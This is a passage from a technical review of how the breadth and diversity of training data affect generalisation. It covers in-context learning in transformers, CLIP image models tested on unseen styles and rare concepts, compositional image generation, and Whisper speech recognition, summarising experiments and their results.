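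The share of possible tasks covered in training doesn't explain the result well either. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 inputs, doubling each time the number of inputs did. But the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the training tasks covered a rapidly shrinking part of it.

This is the best support so far for the strong claim. Below the threshold, more data made the models worse at new tasks. Making the models larger did not help them cross it either. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Adding layers to it or widening it raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model can memorise more. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy.

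It is less clear how long the ability lasts. Below the threshold, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and later drifted back towards memorising. The researchers saw no such reversal above the threshold, even after four times as much training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) mathematically analyses a different artificial setting, in which each task is a topic with its own word frequencies. In that setting, even above a diversity threshold, the model first learns the general solution and eventually switches to one that relies on the known topics. The switch happens later when there are more topics. The specialised solution's excess error is roughly the number of parameters in the process that generated the data, divided by twice the number of training tokens, so a model needs more text to learn more topics. If real models behave this way, a threshold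 measured after one length of training may not hold after longer training.

The threshold also varies between models. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same abrupt change when the training tasks follow a pattern instead of pointing equally in all directions, whatever the test tasks are. In that paper's simplified, exactly solvable transformer, the change comes when there are as many tasks as inputs. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the main transformer needed at least 2,000 tasks per input, and the smaller one needed between about 250 and 500.

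### How different the tasks must be

The test tasks in that experiment were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of tasks also doesn't measure how varied they are, and researchers use "task diversity" to mean several things. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some papers count tasks of one kind, such as different straight lines, while others count kinds of task, such as lines and curves. It also reports that a model trained on several kinds together learned much faster than models trained on each kind alone.

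Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how far apart the training tasks were. Each task had ten hidden weights that together defined a direction. The researchers trained each of 12 models on tasks within a set angle of a central direction, from 15 degrees, where the tasks were all fairly similar, to 180 degrees, where they could point in any direction.

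Models trained on a spread of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside that spread and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, the models did about equally well in every direction. The hardest test tasks pointed almost directly away from the centre of the spread, so they were at least 55 degrees from any task the 120-degree model had trained on. Adding noise to the answers moved the threshold to about 135 degrees. Neither the number of layers in the network nor the number of weights in each task made a difference.

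This is extrapolation, though the region left out of training was small. A spread of 120 degrees covers 75% of all directions when a task has three weights and about 94% when it has ten. Since the threshold was about the same in both cases, it doesn't seem to depend on the share of directions covered.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models to see how spread interacts with the number of tasks, which they varied from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range learned new tasks only within that range. To handle every direction, models needed both many tasks and a wide range. The narrow models had an advantage when the prompt held only a few examples, beating ordinary least squares, the usual general method, on tasks within their range.

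Transformers handle some differences between training and testing less well than a change of direction. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by others in which transformers failed when the inputs came from an unfamiliar distribution, when the relation between inputs and answers changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. They suggest that the failures with unfamiliar inputs may have come from too little variety in the training inputs. Their own test supported this, though the results were noisy.

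Training on a task closely related to the new one can matter more than the number of training tasks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 whole-number tasks, such as addition and reversing digits. Every model was trained for the same number of steps. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number just before a given one. Accuracy on the new task was 0.3% for the model first trained on four tasks and 72% for the model first trained on eight.

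Most of that jump came from one related task, finding the number just after a given one, which was in the set of eight but not the set of four. When the researchers removed it, accuracy fell from 72% to 17%. Training on sixteen tasks gave only 21% accuracy, even though the related task was still included. This was partly because each task got half as much practice, but doubling the training raised accuracy only to 36%. The averages come from three runs that varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain.

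Training on more tasks also made more information about untrained tasks available inside the transformer. Meng and colleagues tested how well a simple linear formula could predict facts about untrained tasks from the model's internal state. The share of variation it explained rose from 0.20 with one training task to 0.37 with 16. But this information did not reliably produce right answers. The model trained on eight tasks still scored zero on sorting and below 1% on least common multiples after 20 examples.

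### The price of preparing for rare tasks

The mix of common and rare tasks also matters. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) proved two results with opposing implications about "heavy-tailed" training distributions, in which more of the tasks are far from the typical ones.

Their result on robustness is about how quickly an ideal model identifies a new task from its prompt. After T examples, the expected mismatch between the task it infers and the true one is at most about

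c × log(1 / π(w)) / T

where π(w) is the density of the training distribution at the true task and c is a constant. There is also a remainder that hardly depends on the training distribution. The rarer the task was in training, the more examples the model needs.

Tasks with a single weight could be drawn from a bell curve or from a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is about 51 under the bell curve and about 10 under the heavy-tailed distribution, so the heavy-tailed model reaches the same guarantee with about a fifth as many examples. The bell curve is slightly better for a task one standard deviation from the centre, where log(1/π) is 1.4, compared with 1.8 under the heavy-tailed distribution.

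The other result gives the cost. A model trained on N tasks will usually do worse on new ones, and the gap is at most proportional to

1 / (δ^(1/q) × √N)

when δ, the chance that the guarantee fails, is small. The number q describes the tail: it is the highest power for which the average of |w|^q is still finite, so a heavier tail has a smaller q. If δ is 1%, the factor 1/δ^(1/q) is 10 for q = 2 and 1.8 for q = 8. Leaving the other constants aside, the heavier-tailed distribution needs about 30 times as many training tasks for the same guarantee. Sequences in which early values strongly affect later ones also increase the number needed.

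Azizian and Hasan's experiments with small transformers showed the same pattern. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, models trained on heavy-tailed task distributions did worse on test tasks near the centre and better on distant ones. The advantage on distant tasks disappeared when there were few training tasks. A developer who expects unusual requests should therefore include more rare tasks, but only if the collection is large enough to contain many of them.

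The guarantee about rare tasks assumes a model that uses its training distribution perfectly, and such a model can't fully learn a task that the distribution rules out. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did learn such tasks above 120 degrees, because they had not learned the ideal rule for their training tasks. Real transformers can therefore do better outside their training range than this theory allows, although nobody has a comparable theory of when they will.

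### What else in the data produces in-context learning

Training on many tasks isn't enough if the model can do them without using the examples in its prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. A character's label normally stayed the same throughout training, so the model could either memorise it or copy the label from a matching character earlier in the sequence. To test for in-context learning, they used two characters that weren't in the training data and labelled them 0 and 1 at random.

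They found four properties of the training data that encouraged the model to use the sequence:

- **Burstiness.** Items came in clusters, as a person's name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times.
- **Many rare classes.** In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer.
- **Changing meanings.** It also improved when a character could have several labels, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence.
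- **Variation within a class.** Twenty people's versions of a character worked better than one fixed image.

In-context learning required both a large number of classes and burstiness, meaning that related items appear together. Only the number of classes is breadth in the ordinary sense, so a broad collection could still fail to produce in-context learning if shuffling kept related items from ever appearing together.

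In most of these experiments, models that learned from context were poor at remembering labels. They managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, memorising the common characters and using context for the rare ones. The character frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to some power. A power of 1 worked best in this experiment, and this is also roughly the value for words in natural languages.

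In-context learning also depended on the network's design. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the new characters, even with the same data and number of parameters.

### Do these results carry over to real data?

Chan and colleagues' training method does not transfer directly to harder images. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that bursty sequences produced in-context learning on Omniglot but not on three collections of photographs. In-context learning appeared on all three when the researchers put exact copies of the final image earlier in the training sequence.

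They explain this by the two skills the model needs: connecting each image with the label beside it, and finding the earlier image that resembles the new one. Each skill is useless without the other, so the model gains little from learning just one. When the earlier image is an exact copy of the new one, the match is easy to find, and the model can then learn to connect images with labels. Ordinary text repeats many words, which may be why language models learn to use context without special help.

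Bratulić and colleagues also offer a different explanation, that extra classes help by making labels harder to memorise. Other obstacles to memorising can have the same effect. With only 200 characters, the model normally failed to learn from context, but it succeeded when the researchers assigned wrong labels in 20% of the training sequences.

For electrical recordings of the brain, the model needed both copies and wrong labels. With both, it identified the movement a person was imagining in 38% to 48% of cases across three unfamiliar datasets, where chance is 33%. With burstiness alone, it was right in 33% to 34%. The method therefore also works on noisy real data, but the gains are modest on two of the three datasets.

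A more basic objection is that the models in these experiments learn differently from language models. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, argue that a transformer trained only on pairs of inputs and answers is trained directly to do in-context learning, whereas language models pick it up from ordinary text, and they treat the two as different phenomena. Models trained directly often fail on tasks outside their training, and one trained on straight lines and cosine curves could not handle combinations of the two. If Breslow and colleagues are right, a threshold of 16,384 regression tasks is little guide to how varied web text needs to be. Raventós and colleagues themselves call the extension to language an open question, since it is unclear what counts as one task in a collection of text.

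Breslow and colleagues tested whether in-context learning requires human language. They gave Evo2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA, examples of 100 rules for changing a string of eight symbols. Each string was made from two different symbols, and the rules included reversing the string and swapping the two symbols. Random DNA letters stood for the symbols. With 128 examples in the prompt, the two larger versions of Evo2 got more than 40% of new strings right. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a similar amount of computing power, got nearly 35% right when random digits stood for the symbols. Both results were higher than the score from always giving the most common answer in the prompt.

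This doesn't show that Evo2 is the better learner. DNA consists of long sequences of the same four letters, so the test looked more like Evo2's training data than Qwen3's. Qwen3 could easily learn to copy a string when the examples came in a familiar layout, but it scored only 12.5% in this one. Evo2's result still counts against one version of the strong claim, because a model trained on a single kind of data learned from context to do tasks its developers had never set it. However, that data was narrow only in kind, since it contained 9.3 trillion letters.

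With real language models, researchers usually can't count the training tasks, and what looks like learning from a prompt may be recall of training data. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) cites strong results on tabular data that cannot be distinguished from memorisation of the test sets. The trade-off that Azizian and Hasan proved is easier to apply to models such as TabPFN, whose developers generate artificial tables for training and so choose the distribution of tasks. Wu and colleagues also varied breadth deliberately when they compared one to 20 sources for UNICON, though a source of real measurements may contain many tasks or very few.

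*From Copying to Composition* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test in real language. It tested several ways of continuing to train SmolLM2-360M, a small language model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. In some runs, 3% of the text was artificial documents that define word endings and then use them. After about 50 million more tokens, these models had improved at in-context tasks in computer code and in Quechua, a South American language. Models trained further on only ordinary documents had not reached the same level after a billion tokens.

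By that point the improved models had read only about 1.5 million tokens of the artificial documents. Some of those documents left out one combination of word and ending, which the model had to infer. Others first showed every combination on another word, and they produced the gain just as quickly. The gain therefore didn't depend on making the model recombine parts in a way it hadn't been shown. It came from a small amount of text that required the model to use definitions given earlier, and a billion tokens of broader text had not had the same effect.

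## Images: whether web-trained models recognise unseen styles

Researchers can delete a whole style of picture from a web collection, retrain a model on the rest and see which abilities it loses. They can't invent every training example with real pictures, as they can with straight lines and made-up words. The most thorough tests of this kind have used CLIP, an image recogniser that OpenAI released in 2021.

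### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. During training, the model receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and has to work out which belong together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, set out the objective. The probability that the model gives to the right caption for picture i is

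pᵢ = exp(aᵢ·bᵢ / T) / [exp(aᵢ·b₁ / T) + … + exp(aᵢ·b_N / T)]

Here aᵢ is the vector for picture i, b₁ to b_N are the vectors for the captions, and the dot product a·b measures how similar two vectors are. The "temperature" T controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect pᵢ. Training lowers the average of −ln pᵢ, along with the same average for choosing the right picture for each caption.

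In an invented example, a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two captions in the batch, and T is 0.05. The right caption then gets a probability of 87%, and the error is 0.14. If the first two similarities were swapped, the probability would be 12% and the error 2.14, so training would push the picture's vector towards that of its own caption.

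The trained model can sort pictures into classes it was never explicitly taught. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption closest to the picture.

CLIP, a model that can choose between captions for a picture, supplies the best controlled evidence on this question because a university group can train one from scratch on public web pictures in several days, using one machine with a few processors. Outsiders can't retrain a large commercial generator with one style left out. CLIP is not a generative model like Stable Diffusion or Veo 3, but it is a component of some generative systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

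### Which part of the recipe makes CLIP robust

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own test set. The original CLIP models lost only 6. They were trained on 400 million images, used captions instead of class labels, had an unusual loss function, and took class names as written prompts. Any of these differences, or the kinds of picture in the training data, could have made them more robust.

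Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out training set size because Taori and colleagues had found that a smaller training set does not lower effective robustness.

To test whether captions make image models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model to match the pictures with this text and another to sort the same pictures into classes. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

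They also tried removing most of the language from the training of a model that was already robust. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then taught it class labels using only the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions.

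The remaining explanations did no better. Training models on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's produced little or no robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, changing the prompts raised effective robustness no more than mixing random guesses into the model's answers could.

The remaining explanation was the training distribution, meaning the kinds of picture in the data and their proportions. Fang and colleagues attributed the result to the greater diversity of the web pictures, but their comparison does not establish this, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways. For example, the Flickr pictures might have been more like the test pictures.

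If diversity itself made models more robust, training on a mix of sources should work better than training on one. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock pictures worked best for recognising sketches, while Reddit pictures made models most robust to objects in unusual positions and settings.

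The researchers then combined 7.5 million Flickr pictures with 7.5 million from the LAION web collection. Models trained on this mix were more robust than models trained on 15 million pictures from the worse source, but less robust than models trained on 15 million from the better one. Training on all 30 million pictures also gave robustness between the two, as did averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source. On these tests, a model trained on both sources was no more robust than two narrower models combined.

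It might still be sensible for a developer who doesn't know what the model will face to mix sources, because the best source differs from test to test. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found similar differences in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, which compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. The CLIP models were more robust on six of ten visual factors, including changes in colour and texture, but less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects. Models trained on LAION coped better with unusual shapes, and models trained on OpenAI's own collection coped better with unusual poses and backgrounds. The pattern was the same for models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION pictures.

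### Removing copies of the test pictures

CLIP might also do well because its training data includes exact or near copies of the test pictures, which is called sample contamination. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of black-and-white sketches. LAION's 400-million-picture collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model recognised 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those with no similar picture there.

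A fair comparison with ImageNet models requires removing more than duplicates from LAION. For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet picture was, so that LAION was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet.

Removing close matches to the test sketches from CLIP's training data eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. The close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

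Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training on 100 million pictures gave roughly the same accuracy on six ImageNet tests as training on the 200 million they had started with. They had kept the pictures most like those tests, so the ones they removed may well matter for other uses.

The researchers also recognised that their method left some sketches in the training data. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could have been combining what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. Such recombination would require some experience of sketches.

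### Removing a whole style

Domain contamination occurs when the training data includes pictures in the same style as a test's pictures, even if it includes none of the test pictures themselves. To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove every sketch, painting and similar picture from LAION (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

The researchers first labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label covered mixed and unclear cases. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted for each group belonged there. This discarded many genuine photographs but let few sketches into the natural group.

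Running the classifiers on a version of LAION with 200 million pictures and no near-duplicates produced two collections. LAION-Natural has 57 million natural pictures, nearly all photographs, and LAION-Rendition has 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the 200 million pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The data left after the 2023 deletions was still at least 6.4% renditions, so those experiments had tested CLIP on a style that was in its training data.

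The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million pictures. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned tests, in per cent.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

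When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The random LAION pictures probably included only four to eight million clear renditions, along with many mixed cases, but these were enough to more than double accuracy on renditions. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on random pictures. That ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures, so adding more photographs seems unlikely to close the gap.

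Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". OOD (out-of-domain) generalization here means success on a style absent from the training data. CLIP had seen millions of sketches, but researchers kept testing it with tests designed for ImageNet models, which had seen almost none. In this report's terms, they mistook coverage of the style for extrapolation to a new one.

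"Illusion" is a fair word for most of the effect, but not all of it. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. Still, the extreme variety of subjects in the 57 million photographs was a poor substitute for variety in style.

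Building a clean collection for every style would be expensive. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead describes making a trained CLIP model forget certain styles and then testing it on them. The results suggest that the best fine-tuning methods for familiar styles may not be the best for new ones. However, the model may not forget a style completely, so retraining without that style is the more convincing test.

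In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test from six invented distortions that web pictures are unlikely to contain. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and another covers it with geometric shapes. Older tests used blur and noise, which are common in web pictures. The new test was also much further from LAION than an older test was, as measured by the features that a CLIP model extracts.

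The researchers tested 58 vision models and, on a sample, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best people. This is good evidence that some models can handle distortions they have probably never seen, which limits how far the pessimistic result on sketches applies.

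It is not clear that broad data explains web-trained models' success with unseen styles. The scores of nine models pretrained on the same two billion web pictures had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common tests of this kind. Something besides the pretraining data must account for much of the difference.

### Four training mixtures

Removing every rendition from the training data shows what CLIP loses when it is trained only on photographs, but not whether training on paintings and clip art would help it with sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training CLIP models on different mixtures of styles while keeping the total amount of data similar.

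They used photographs as the base and added pictures from DomainNet, a labelled collection of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "Quickdraw" doodles that depict the same classes of object. They divided the classes into one group that could appear in the test style during training and another kept for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy on sketches of the second group. The last row gives, for reference, the accuracy of a model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes.

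| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and sketches of the first group | 19.2 |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, all other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes as well | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the model had never trained on a set of sketches. This closed 43% of the accuracy gap between training on photographs alone and also training on the tested sketches. Because the amount of data was similar, this is one of the clearest benefits of breadth in the image experiments. Kempf and colleagues found the same pattern with larger base collections, other network designs and another loss function.

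Some of the added styles helped a lot, and a few slightly lowered accuracy on the test style. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that mixing sources can dilute a good one, and suggests that a developer should choose styles related to the expected use instead of collecting as many as possible.

Surprisingly, the table shows that sketches of the first group of classes did not help. If every sketch the model has seen shows something from that group, it may have learned to treat the sketch style as evidence for those classes. It would then pick one of them when tested on a sketch of something else.

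To check this, the researchers replaced the first group's sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, so the shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles included, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The best of these models covered 70% of the distance to the reference point without seeing a sketch of any tested class. The models were combining a known style with known objects, which probably explains much of why CLIP still did well in 2023 after the closest matches to the test were removed from its training data.

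Recombination failed almost completely on the Quickdraw doodles. With the broadest mixture, the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style and a model could lower its training error by grouping all the doodles near the word "quickdraw". When they removed the style from the captions, the vectors for doodles did move closer to those for other pictures of the same objects, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

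The researchers then looked inside the network for the units that mattered most to each answer. A dog in a painting and a dog in clip art used many of the same units, while a doodled dog shared fewer with either. The model seems to have developed a partly separate set of units for doodles, which worked for the classes it had seen as doodles in training but was not connected to what it had learned about the other classes. Sharing more units correlated with success, but the researchers did not test whether forcing the model to share units would improve accuracy.

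Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP models were consistently better. This result doesn't fit well with the 2022 experiments. Language may therefore contribute something, perhaps because captions describe more of a picture than a class label does.

### Rare objects and rare pairings

Besides having an unfamiliar style, a picture can show an object that is rare on the web. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this rarity matters for CLIP models and image generators. They estimated how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five training collections, counting a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture.

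Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

So each tenfold increase in pictures brings roughly the same gain. To use invented numbers, a model that recognises an object 40% of the time after a thousand examples and 50% after ten thousand would need a hundred thousand to reach 60%. Udandarao and colleagues argue that this kind of success shouldn't be called zero-shot, because the models had usually seen many examples of the concept in training.

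The trend could have arisen because the training data contains more near-copies of the test pictures for common concepts. To test this, the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions.

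Frequency may not be the whole cause, because rare concepts such as the wormsnake are often also harder to tell apart from similar ones than common concepts such as the dog are. For the image generators, the main measure was an automatic score of how attractive the picture looked, which is a poor test of whether it matched the prompt. Scores for prompt matching and human ratings did show similar trends.

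The researchers then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts that were rare in all the collections, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, although the gap was narrower for the larger models. Three versions of Stable Diffusion, all now several years old, often drew the wrong thing when asked for a rare concept such as an ocarina.

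Collecting more web data may not fix this. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection, and the collections had similar patterns of common and rare concepts even though their makers had chosen and filtered them differently. A larger sample from the same source would contain more examples of rare concepts such as eggnog, but the number of examples of common ones such as dogs would grow in proportion. Developers who want a model to learn rare concepts probably have to seek out examples of them deliberately.

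Unusual pairings cause errors even when both objects are common. Qu and Xie measured how strongly two words go together in LAION's captions, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))]

If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they should occur together in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they occur together in 0.1%, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10 and the PMI is positive. Dividing by the frequency of each word separates the effect of a rare pairing from the effect of a rare object.

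Researchers generated 200,000 pictures that each contained an ImageNet object and something else, then tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the most unusual pairings than for the 5% with the most common. A larger model reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. In real photographs, pasting in a small picture of an object that seldom appears with the main one also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points.

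Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut that gap to one point on new edited photographs, but made little difference on the generated pictures. The model had apparently learned to cope with pasted objects, but not with unusual combinations of objects in general. Answers from LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process images, also depended on how objects were paired, so the weakness can carry over to a model that generates text.

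### New combinations in image generators

An image generator has to produce the combination, while CLIP only has to recognise it. Showing that a generated picture is new is difficult because it requires searching the training data for similar images.

*Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a generator trained on ImageNet by finding the five training pictures closest in meaning to each generated one. The model could draw a bonsai, although ImageNet has no such label. The search found bonsai trees among the training pictures, so the subject was not new to the model. The model could also draw a teapot on a mountain, which the paper counts as a new combination of things in the training pictures. These examples were selected, so they show that the model can combine familiar things in new ways, but not how often it succeeds.

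*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) took a similar approach with captions. One prompt asked for a cow jumping over a candlestick. Only two training captions contained both "cow" and "candlestick", and neither described that scene. The paper also found that a small generator and the larger SDXL both represented animal words more like other animal words than like words for styles, actions or foods. This separation would make it easier to swap one animal for another without changing the action. However, nobody knows which of the prompts were new to SDXL.

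A generator may also have learned more combinations than it produces in ordinary use. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a method that finds the relevant parts inside a trained generator and combines them to steer image generation, without retraining. Its success with unseen combinations suggests that the model already contained what was needed to produce them. The method works only if the model has learned each part. The paper argues that this restricts large models less, because broad pretraining supplies so many parts that most new requests are new combinations of familiar things.

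This is probably the best argument for breadth in image generation, but it assumes that models reliably combine the parts they know. Sethi and colleagues' toy generators learned to combine colours and shapes after seeing enough pairings, but they did not manage every kind of pairing. With three-quarters of the combinations in training, a model asked for a new combination of colour and number drew the right number of objects 97.4% of the time. For new combinations of shape and number, the number was right 46.4% of the time and the shapes only 10%. Most of those pictures had touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one.

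Asking a model for something outside its training range could also make it get familiar parts of the picture wrong. One model learned size, position, shape and colour together. When the researchers asked for a position outside the range it had seen, it missed the position every time, and its accuracy on familiar shapes fell from 100% to 32%. Its accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. Asking for an unfamiliar size did not affect position, shape or colour.

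A suitable inductive bias helped with unfamiliar sizes, although extra training pictures had not. Two standard ways of feeding the requested size into the network gave less than 10% accuracy outside the training range. Scaling the size value raised this to about 50%.

Sethi and colleagues also gave the same kinds of request to eight pretrained text-to-image models, whose training data was far broader than a few thousand coloured shapes. None followed the requested size, and the best model drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. Web captions rarely give the exact size of objects, so these models may have had little chance to learn what the size requests meant.

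## Audio: broad speech recognisers against narrow ones

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Its output is easier to score than a generated picture, because most recordings have one right transcript. Many collections of transcribed speech are public, so researchers can train a recogniser on one and test it on others.

### Whisper's training data

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a broad recogniser that is now very widely used. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, while a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours. The audio included 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English translations.

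The transcripts were whatever text people had posted with the audio. The team wanted variety in the recordings but not in the quality of the transcripts, so they filtered the text heavily. Many transcripts came from older speech recognisers, which often leave out commas or write everything in capitals, so the team deleted transcripts with these signs. They also removed near-duplicates and checked that the text was in the same language as the audio. After training a first model, they looked at the sources on which it made the most errors and removed those with incomplete or badly aligned transcripts.

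Most of the collection's 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh speech with English translations was English speech that the language detector had mistaken for Welsh. Whisper translated Welsh badly, even though the collection appeared to have more translated speech for Welsh than for French or Spanish.

Whisper splits audio into 30-second pieces and converts each into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. One transformer, the encoder, processes the spectrogram. Another, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, much like a language model, but it uses the encoder's output as well as the text so far. Markers at the start of the text set the language and the task, so the same model can transcribe and translate.

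### Word and character error rates

The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The character error rate is the same calculation with characters instead of words. If a model writes "the cap sat" for "the cat sat", its word error rate is one in three, or 33%, and its character error rate is one in 11, or 9%, counting spaces. Both rates can exceed 100% if the model adds enough text. Researchers often prefer character error rates for comparing languages, because some languages have much longer words than others.

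Harmless differences in style also count as errors unless someone removes them first. Radford and colleagues wrote rules that, for example, treat "you're" and "you are" as the same. They developed these rules while looking at Whisper's output, which could have given it an advantage. When they tried another team's rules, the results were similar on most tests, but on three their own rules helped Whisper noticeably more.

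### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

The paper's main comparison model for Whisper was a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech, about 960 hours of audiobook readings. Both models had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's standard test. On 13 other tests, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the LibriSpeech model 29.3%. The percentage reduction in errors with Whisper, calculated for each test and then averaged, was 55.2%.

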